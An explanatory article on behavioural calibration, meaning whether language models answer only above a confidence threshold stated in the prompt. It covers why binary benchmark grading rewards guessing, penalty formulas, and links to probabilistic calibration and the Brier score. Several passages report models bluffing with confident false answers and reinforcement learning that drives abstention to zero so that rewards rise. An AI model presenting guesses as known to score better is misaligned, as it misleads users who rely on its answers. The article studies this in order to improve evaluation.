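# Behavioural calibration: whether a language model answers or abstains according to a stated confidence threshold

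## Why do language models guess when they are unsure?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people often use them to look things up. When asked a factual question, a model can give the right answer, give a wrong answer, or abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. A model bluffs when it presents a specific answer as known despite having little confidence in it, so a bluff, unlike a hallucination, can turn out to be right.

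In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proposed testing language models for what they called behavioural calibration. Roughly, a model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers only when its confidence is above the threshold stated in the question, whatever that threshold is. The proposal grew out of their explanation of why models guess when they are unsure, and it makes little sense without it.

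Examples of language models bluffing are easy to find. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (the Production Guild of Great Britain does use those initials), and none said that it didn't know. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account from OpenAI, where three of the journal paper's four authors worked, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for Kalai's birthday. A system that had the date stored would presumably have repeated it, so the inconsistency was a sign of low confidence, but a user who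 asks only once would not see it.

Some of this guessing starts in pretraining, the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict the next word and so to produce plausible text even about facts it has rarely seen. Later stages should remove it. In a short talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argued that hallucination could in principle fall to zero, because a model can always say "I don't know". He and his three co-authors blame the guessing that remains on the way the field grades its models.

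### Binary grading

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The most common rule is binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct response and 0 for anything else. Answering "I don't know" therefore earns the same score as a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues prove this formally in Observation 1. Suppose a model faces a question with a finite list of plausible responses. It is told that grading is binary and that abstentions earn 0, but not which answers the grader will accept. Whatever probability the model assigns to each response being correct, abstaining never gives the highest expected score. This is because the grader accepts at least one response on the list, so the responses' probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1. (The sum can exceed 1 because a grader may accept several wordings.) At least one response must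 therefore have a probability above zero, which gives it an expected score above zero, while abstaining has an expected score of zero.

When only correct answers earn points, guessing scores better on average than abstaining, even if the chance of being right is tiny. OpenAI gives the example of a model that is asked for a birthday it can't determine and guesses "September 10," which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, guessing earns between two and three points on average and produces about 997 false birthdays. A model that answers "I don't know" every time scores zero and ranks lower.

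Observation 1 identifies the behaviour that scores best, but it doesn't show that real models respond to this incentive. Whether they do depends on how scores feed back into models, which happens in two main ways. A developer can use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces answers and behaviour that earned points becomes more likely. A developer can also use the score to decide which models and techniques to keep.

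Experiments directly support the first route. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Before this training, under a prompt that allowed abstaining, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5% of the test questions, got 23.0% right and got 44.5% wrong. Afterwards it never abstained, and it got 37.0% right and 63.0% wrong. Llama-3.1-8B also stopped abstaining, but its share of wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because its accuracy rose by more than its abstention rate fell. Whether the training produced more errors therefore depended on how much it improved the model's accuracy. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports the same decline in abstention on unanswerable questions and attributes it to rewards that do not discourage overconfidence.

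Kalai and colleagues tested a crude safeguard on four leading models using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replaced the answer with "I don't know". The safeguard reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard.

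### How common is it?

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards as of mid-2025. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Even there, "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply with invented facts.

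The ten benchmarks were chosen for their influence and don't cover every test in use. One of the leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a project with hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know", including one on social bias where it is often the correct answer. But influence is the right criterion if the concern is what developers optimise for, and several of the ten also appear in Google's and OpenAI's own reports on their models.

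This scoring practice has continued since the survey. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, examines four other standard benchmarks and finds that none gives credit for declining to answer, while a blind guess on the two multiple-choice benchmarks earns a quarter of a point on average. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) likewise describes counting only correct answers as the default for multiple-choice tests of language models.

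Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports results on 1,000 questions that Google selected and corrected from the original SimpleQA. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has followed every question with an instruction to guess, which begins "This is a guessing game, not a test", and it scores plain accuracy. Abstentions fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. The choice is defensible because models given only the question differed in when they abstained, so their accuracy depended on how readily they guessed as well as on their knowledge. When every model guesses, accuracy is a cleaner measure of knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a model abstains when it should.

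Epoch AI's earlier figures are also evidence against the view that grading incentives alone explain guessing. On the bare questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the companies that made these models face much the same leaderboards. Binary grading encourages guessing, but developers can counteract it, and Ravikumar credits honesty training with narrowing the gap in deployed models.

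### Coverage and accuracy among answered questions

A single accuracy figure does not show whether a model abstains or guesses when it is unsure, but two other figures together do. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Accuracy among answered questions, which Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted", is the share of those answers that are correct. Ordinary accuracy is the product of the two.

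OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA make a good example. The last two rows follow from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than the other model on ordinary accuracy, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. When it gives an answer, that answer is right about one time in four, compared with nearly one in two for the other model.

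Coverage and accuracy among answered questions need to be read together. A model could reach 100% accuracy among answered questions by answering only one question that it was sure of. Together, the two figures can show whether a model abstains on the right questions. If it abstained at random, its coverage would fall but its accuracy among answered questions would stay about the same. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a model that learned to abstain on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, because it would have answered most of the skipped questions incorrectly.

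### The break-even rule

How much coverage should a model give up for fewer errors? That depends on how bad an error is, so the scoring rule needs a price for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the error penalty. Let *q* be the chance that the model's answer to a given question is correct. With probability *q* the model gains 1 point, and with probability 1 − *q* it loses *L* points, so the expected score for answering is

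*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−*L*) = *q* − *L*(1 − *q*).

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice exactly when

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*) > 0,

which rearranges to *q*(1 + *L*) > *L*, and then to

*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. Solving for the penalty gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), the penalty that makes it best for a model to answer only when its confidence is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues use four settings. The last two columns show the expected score for answering at two values of *q*.

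| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score if *q* = 0.6 | Expected score if *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer in the first three rows and abstain in the fourth. With a 60% chance, it should abstain in the third row as well. The top row is binary grading, where answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. The penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1, reaching 99 at a threshold of 0.99.

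The same rule can be written without a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues do this in most of their experiments, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and *t* for abstaining. If *t* is 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version. *Measuring short-form factuality* had already suggested a fixed penalty for SimpleQA, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) builds the rule into training, suggesting a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

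A small penalty for errors reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models above. With a penalty of *L* points per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*L* per hundred questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*L*, so the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about 0.04. At a penalty of 1, they score −4 and −51, both below the 0 that a program would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

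According to *Check The Scoreboard*, people have complained since 1936 that counting right answers encourages students to guess. The paper describes the usual remedy, negative marking, which deducts 1/(*n* − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with *n* options. With that penalty, the formula gives a threshold of 1/*n*, which is the chance of picking the right option at random. Guessing at random then gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out even one option should still answer.

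C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is the classic engineering treatment of pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. Chow's optimal rule is to refuse whenever the probability of the likeliest label falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a refusal. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace the study of such systems back to Chow and others around 1970. They give medical diagnosis as a typical use, since a person can take over the doubtful cases.

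Unlike Chow's classifier, a language model can take the scoring rule as part of its input. Examiners usually tell students the penalty for a wrong answer, but penalties for language models have mostly been applied only at scoring and left out of the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule alongside the question, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the question doesn't state the rule, so a model can't determine whether an answer it is 60% confident in will gain or lose points on average.

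## What is behavioural calibration?

The definition comes from section 4.2 of the preprint that Vempala and three OpenAI researchers posted on 4 September 2025. They suggested adding an instruction to each test question that begins "Answer only if you are > *t* confident" and then gives the scoring rule, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The tester replaces *t* with a number, such as 0.75.

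The best policy at every threshold is then to answer only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The four researchers called this "behavioral calibration". A behaviourally calibrated model has to produce "the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident", but it never has to state its confidence as a probability.

The first version of the preprint contains two slips. Where it introduces the term, it says the model abstains when its probability of being correct is "greater than the target". This should be "lower", since a model that followed the printed wording would answer only the questions it was less sure of. The preprint also gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2 instead of 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that was 70% sure would gain on average by answering, even though it should abstain below 75%. The preprint's online record listed no revised version as of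 September 2025, but Kalai and colleagues give both the rule and the penalty correctly in the journal article, and Vempala also has the model abstain below the target in his talk.

### The narrow and wide readings

Most researchers read the definition narrowly, as a choice between answering and abstaining. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) want a model to answer if and only if its confidence is at least *t*. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) derive nearly the same rule from the scoring, under which answering is strictly better only when confidence is above *t*. The rules differ only when confidence is exactly *t*, which doesn't matter because both choices then have the same expected score.

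But "the most useful response" can also mean something between a full answer and "I don't know". For example, a model asked for someone's birthday might give "30 September" a 40% chance of being right, "in September" 60%, and "in autumn" (September to November) 85%. Under the wide reading, the model should give the most specific response that reaches the threshold.

| Threshold *t* | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
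|---|---|---|
| 0 | "30 September" | "30 September" |
| 0.5 | "I don't know" | "in September" |
| 0.75 | "I don't know" | "in autumn" |
| 0.9 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The wide reading is more appealing, since someone who is told "in September" has learned something, but it needs a separate measure of how useful a response is, which the preprint doesn't provide. The scoring in the sample instruction doesn't fill this gap. Suppose the grader accepts any true description of the date. At a threshold of 0.5, where a mistake loses 1 point, "30 September" has an expected score of −0.2, "in September" 0.2 and "in autumn" 0.7. The vaguest answer, "on some day of the year", would score highest, with a full point. If the grader instead accepts only the full date, "in September" counts as a mistake and the model is back to the narrow choice.

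Research on answers at several levels of detail has produced such measures. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, start from a case much like the invented one. When they asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, its responses included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, of which only the year was right. They built a set of about 12,000 questions whose accepted answers run from specific to general, and gave more credit for specific answers. They also tested a method that samples several responses and returns the most informative statement consistent with all of them. This method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average when an answer at any accepted level counted as correct.

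*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes the closest formal match to the wide reading, a procedure for longer texts. The procedure splits a text into single claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates its confidence in those too. The procedure keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. In the paper's example, Google's Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, when the vaguer claim "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true. Across five models and two benchmarks, the procedure beat deleting the doubtful claims by up to 36% on a measure that combines errors with the information kept. The surrounding program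 applies the threshold in this procedure, whereas a behaviourally calibrated model has to act on a threshold stated in its prompt.

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained models to choose how specific an answer to give. They sampled 20 responses to each question about when and where famous people were born and died. The training target was the most specific answer on which at least 16 responses agreed, or "I don't know" if there was none. This fixes the required agreement at 80%, so a user can't ask for more or less caution.

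One of their comparisons shows how much partial knowledge the narrow reading can ignore. Before training, Ministral 3 3B got 38% of the dates right, but cutting its more precise answers down to the year raised this to 75%. Training helped the three smaller models, but the largest, Gemma 4 31B, often did worse than its untrained version on new kinds of question. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons where it did worse, training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

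Ellinger and Groh's scoring also raises a difficulty for the preprint's definition, which applies the same threshold at every level of detail. A wrong answer loses 1 point however detailed it is, while a correct answer earns more, on a logarithmic scale, the further it narrows down a 1,000-year window. By their formula, a correct full date earns 1 point, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct decade about 0.36. If a correct answer earns *G*, answering beats abstaining when *q* is above 1/(1 + *G*), which is 50% for the full date, 65% for the year and 74% for the decade. A vaguer answer needs more confidence because it earns less if correct.

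*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that too much vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting how much detail a system keeps alongside how often its claims are supported. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem in mathematical solutions by keeping the whole text and highlighting the doubtful steps, because replacing a step with "I don't know" would often make the rest incoherent.

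### What stays the same when the threshold changes

For a behaviourally calibrated model, "consistent across confidence levels" means that the rule and the model's confidence in each answer stay the same at every threshold. Its responses still change with the threshold. If it has a 70% chance of being right about something, it should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

A model that declines a question at one threshold should therefore decline it at every higher one. If *A*(*t*) is the set of questions it answers at threshold *t*, which are those with *q* > *t*, then *A*(0.75) is contained in *A*(0.5), because any *q* above 0.75 is also above 0.5. In general, the sets are nested, with each one containing the sets for all higher thresholds. For example, if *q* is 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95 for three questions, the model answers all three at a threshold of 0.5, the last two at 0.75 and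 only the last at 0.9. Under the wide reading, answers can also lose detail as the threshold rises, but they should never gain any.

Nested sets don't prove that a model is behaviourally calibrated. A model whose confidence was always 20 points too high would still produce them, but would answer too many questions at most thresholds. A model that ignored the instruction and answered everything would also produce nested sets.

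The threshold also applies to each question separately. He and colleagues aim for an accuracy of at least *t* on the questions a model answers. A model that follows the rule will meet this goal on average, but a model can also meet it while breaking the rule on some questions. At a threshold of 0.7, a model could answer one question with 95% confidence and another with 55%, for an average of 75%, although it should have declined the second.

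Nesting is rarely perfect in practice, partly because chat systems usually pick each word at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce an answer once and "I don't know" the next time. Suppose a model answers 73% of the time when its confidence is ten points above the threshold, and 27% of the time when it is ten points below. If its confidence on a question is 70%, it has a 27% chance of declining at a threshold of 0.6 and a 27% chance of answering at 0.8. When asked once at each threshold, it therefore does both about 7% of the time, which breaks nesting. Asking many times at each threshold removes most of this noise and shows the rate of answering falling from 73% to 27%.

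Sampling can also change the answer, as it did with Bils's birthday, and a different answer may be more or less likely to be right. On a problem that takes several steps, a model might find no solution at the lower threshold and abstain, then find one at the higher threshold and answer. Both decisions could be correct given what the model had worked out each time, even though together they break the nesting.

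A model's switch from answering to abstaining can be gradual even without random sampling. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They modelled the chance of abstaining as a smooth curve that falls as confidence rises, and called the width of the uncertain zone around the threshold the "policy temperature". Three of the four models they analysed always gave their most likely response, so sampling could not have made their switch gradual. A more likely reason is that no single measurement captures all of a model's confidence. The probability a model assigned to its answer and the confidence it reported in words each helped to predict whether it would abstain.

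### Why state the threshold?

If the threshold is hidden, a model has to settle on one set of questions to answer, and unless the model is always correct, no set is right for every threshold. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right should answer at a threshold of 0.5 but abstain at 0.75. Stating the threshold in the instruction lets the model answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

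Kalai and colleagues' journal article shows that GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA because it was more cautious, not because it knew less. Without scoring instructions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

According to the preprint, a single model "may be best" across all thresholds, but this isn't guaranteed even for a model that follows the rule perfectly. Suppose two models both do so. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, while the second is certain to be right on 30% of the questions and has no chance on the rest. At a threshold of 0, the first scores 0.6 per question and the second 0.3. At 0.75, the first always abstains and scores 0, while the second still scores 0.3. Stating the threshold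 removes the conflict over how cautious to be, but models can still differ in which questions they can answer and how reliably.

Stating the penalty in the instruction also makes grading objective, even when the number is arbitrary or random. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but this depends on the question, the application and the user. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift. Developers would therefore struggle to agree on a hidden penalty, and could fairly complain about being graded on one. It is unclear whether users would ever state a penalty themselves.

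### The change of terms in *Nature*

The journal article, published in *Nature* on 22 April 2026, does not use the term "behavioral calibration". Kalai and colleagues now call questions that include their scoring rules "open rubric" questions, and they refer to a "correctness threshold" instead of the preprint's confidence target. They use "controllable abstention" for what a model shows when it performs well across penalties. They want to reward models for being correct as often as possible while abstaining below the stated threshold, which is the narrow reading. They describe the division into correct, incorrect and abstaining as deliberately simple.

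The old term is still used elsewhere, including by He and colleagues in October 2026. The two terms aren't quite interchangeable. Controllable abstention, as the article describes it, requires good scores, so a model needs knowledge as well as restraint. Behavioural calibration requires only that a model follow the rule, so a model that knew very little could achieve it perfectly by abstaining on nearly everything at high thresholds and guessing when the threshold was zero.

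## How does it differ from probabilistic calibration?

In its older sense, calibration is about stated probabilities. A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) explains it with a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other figure. Similarly, a language model is probabilistically calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct, so that about 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are correct. Behavioural calibration concerns only whether the model answers or abstains, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence.

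A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Dawid noted that a forecaster who always gave the long-run frequency of rain would be well calibrated. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, that forecaster would say 30% every morning, which wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### Expected calibration error

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used expected calibration error, which has become a standard measure. The measure sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

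| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is (10 × 20 + 6 × 10 + 4 × 5)/20 = 14 percentage points. The model could reduce this to zero by stating 55% for every answer, since 11 of the 20 are correct. Like the constant forecast of rain, the stated confidence would then not help a reader tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

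Guo and colleagues found that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On one set of images, a five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was substantially overconfident. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, as shown in plots reprinted in the OpenAI preprint that introduced behavioural calibration.

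### Where does the probability come from?

There are several ways to get a probability from a language model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods and sorts them into three types: those based on token probabilities, on verbalised confidence, and on agreement among repeated answers.

A model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, an answer with three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of about 0.65. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so some methods adjust for length.

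Verbalised confidence is a figure the model writes out, such as "80% sure". *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) points out that this method also works for models whose token probabilities are inaccessible.

The third type needs several answers to the same question. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which six of ten answers match, so the confidence is 0.6. However, a model can be consistently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test of a method of this kind, which scored disagreement among five sampled answers, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the method would pick out the wrong one only 58% of the time, when chance is 50%.

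The three types often give different figures for the same answer, and researchers have not settled which is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which verbalised confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another in which token probabilities did better for less common questions, and a third in which agreement beat verbalised confidence. It also shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers. A claim that a model is probabilistically calibrated is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain the probability.

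### The phrasing problem

Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, but a user wants to know how likely the claim is to be true. *Empirical evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Science* (2023) illustrates the difference with "Japan's capital is Tokyo" and "Tokyo is Japan's capital". If a model gives each sentence a probability of 48%, either figure alone suggests serious doubt, even though the model gives a total probability of 96% to Tokyo being the capital.

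The problem grows quickly with length. If a sentence has ten places where either of two wordings would do, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to write it. Even a model that is certain of the content might give each version a probability below 0.1%. The OpenAI preprint notes that there may be "exponentially many ways to phrase correct responses", which makes it impractical to list them all and add up their probabilities.

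*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) gets around this by sampling answers, grouping those that mean the same, and assigning probabilities to the meanings. The program sometimes treats two answers as equivalent when they aren't quite, so the groups can depend on the order of the comparisons, though this caused no noticeable trouble in practice. Methods based on agreement also need this grouping, because exact matching would count two wordings of one answer as a disagreement.

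Another solution is to use the probability of a short response with fixed wording. A program can ask the model whether its answer is true or false and read the probability of "true". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does something similar with the digits 0 to 9, each standing for a band of confidence. It averages the midpoints of the ten bands, weighting each by the probability the model gives its digit.

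Testing behaviour avoids the problem because it doesn't require the probability of any wording. A grader still has to recognise a correct answer however it is phrased. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiments, the grader was another language model, GPT-4.1, but it judged only one reply at a time, so the other replies the tested model might have given didn't matter.

Verbalised confidence has the same advantage, since the model gives one figure for its answer however it phrases that answer. The phrasing problem is therefore a reason to avoid raw token probabilities, but not to prefer abstention to verbalised confidence. The preprint criticises verbalised confidence because it can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

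### Neither property implies the other

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues examined the benchmark. They argue that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination, and support this with two extreme cases.

Calibration error doesn't measure how often a model's answers are wrong. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero, because its confidence matches its accuracy. If it answered every question correctly but still stated 0% confidence, its calibration error would be 100%, the highest possible.

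These cases also show that a model can have one kind of calibration without the other. The model that is always wrong has perfect figures but breaks the behavioural rule, because it should abstain at every threshold above zero and doesn't. The model that is always right follows the rule by answering at every threshold below 1, even though its figures are the worst possible.

Kalai and colleagues think it may often be better to withhold an answer than to give it with the label "0% confident", particularly for people who disregard low-confidence warnings. They accept that such labels can be useful, and one could argue that a labelled answer does little harm and isn't a bluff, since the model doesn't present it as known.

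A model can also have one kind of calibration without the other in less extreme cases. Suppose two models face the same questions, and each has a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 30% chance on the rest. The first states these probabilities correctly but answers every question, whatever the threshold, so it is only probabilistically calibrated. The second is only behaviourally calibrated, because it answers when its chance of being right meets the threshold and abstains otherwise, but says it is 99% sure every time.

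The accurate reporter has a calibration error of zero. At a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, it averages 0.6 points on the easier half of the questions and −1.8 on the harder half, or −0.6 overall. The good abstainer skips the harder half and averages 0.3 overall. But at a threshold of 0, where it answers everything and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 39 percentage points. At 0.75 the error falls to 9 percentage points, because the good abstainer gives only answers with a 90% chance of being right. Its stated confidence is no more informative than before, so a calibration error calculated only from the answers a model gives depends partly on when it abstains.

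Each model's shortcoming can be corrected without changing the model. A program could withhold the accurate reporter's answer whenever its stated confidence is below the threshold, and the combined system would then follow the behavioural rule. For the good abstainer, a tester could ask each question at many thresholds and note where the model stops answering. The model would stop at 0.9 for half the questions and 0.3 for the rest, and these implied probabilities would pass Dawid's test even though its stated ones fail.

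### From thresholds to the Brier score

A stated probability can therefore represent the model's decisions to answer or abstain at every threshold. Wu and colleagues use this direct mathematical link between the two kinds of calibration to design a training reward.

They give a correct answer 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. These are the earlier scheme's scores of 1, 0 and *t*, doubled and then reduced by 1, so the best decision doesn't change.

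Now suppose the model states a confidence *c*, and answers whenever *c* is at least *t*. Let *v* be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that answering earns 2*v* − 1 points. To find its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, split the range at *c*:

- For thresholds from 0 to *c*, the model answers. This contributes *c*(2*v* − 1) = 2*cv* − *c*.
- For thresholds from *c* to 1, it abstains. This contributes the integral of 2*t* − 1 from *c* to 1, which is *c* − *c*².

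Adding the two gives

average score = 2*cv* − *c*².

Because *v* is either 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so the formula equals *v* − (*c* − *v*)². The squared term is the Brier score, a common measure of error for probability forecasts. The average score is therefore 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

If the true probability of being correct is *q*, the expected value is 2*cq* − *c*², which is highest when *c* = *q*. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore gets the highest expected value by stating 60% confidence.

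| Stated confidence *c* | Score if correct | Score if wrong | Expected score at *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model does best by reporting 0.6. If it reports 0.9, it answers at every threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, where it should abstain. Answering scores 0.2 on average and abstaining would score 2*t* − 1, so the expected loss at each of these thresholds is 2(*t* − 0.6), which rises from 0 to 0.6 and averages 0.3. These thresholds make up 0.3 of the full range, so the total loss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the difference between 0.36 and 0.27. In general, the loss from misreporting is (*c* − *q*)².

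A scoring rule for stated probabilities is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, a score at a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold the report falls. At a threshold of 75%, a model with a 60% chance of being right could report 10% and get the same score, since it would abstain either way. Averaging the score over all thresholds makes it strictly proper.

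The result is much older than language models. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues, and credits Schervish with clarifying in 1989 that it is an average over decisions with different costs. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) lists earlier work on such threshold-based scores and calls any claim that they are new "untenable".

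The Brier form depends on weighting every threshold equally. Flores and colleagues discuss a complaint from medical statistics that equal weighting includes thresholds no clinician would use. They propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision. Wu and colleagues also try giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to a logarithmic score.

The scoring scheme also affects the weighting. Under the preprint's scheme, where a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the best decision at each threshold is the same as before, but the average score for a wrong answer is *c* + ln(1 − *c*). This is about −1.4 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and −3.6 at 0.99, and it falls without limit as *c* approaches 1. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score, but extreme overconfidence is penalised far more heavily than under the Brier form.

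The averaged score also measures more than calibration. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes how the Brier score splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss. The refinement loss reflects how well the forecasts separate one outcome from the other. The accurate reporter, which states 90% on half its questions and 30% on the rest, would average 0.45 by this formula. If it stated 60% every time, it would average 0.36, although its calibration error would be zero in both cases.

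### When statements and decisions disagree

The derivation assumes that the model answers exactly when its stated confidence reaches the threshold. Neither the accurate reporter nor the good abstainer does this, so the score calculated from their stated confidence differs from the average score their decisions earn across all thresholds.

| | Calibration error at *t* = 0 | Score from stated confidence | Score from actual decisions |
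|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reporter | 0 points | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Good abstainer | 39 points | 0.21 | 0.45 |

A tester who looked only at these two models' stated confidence would rank the one that abstains less reliably above the other.

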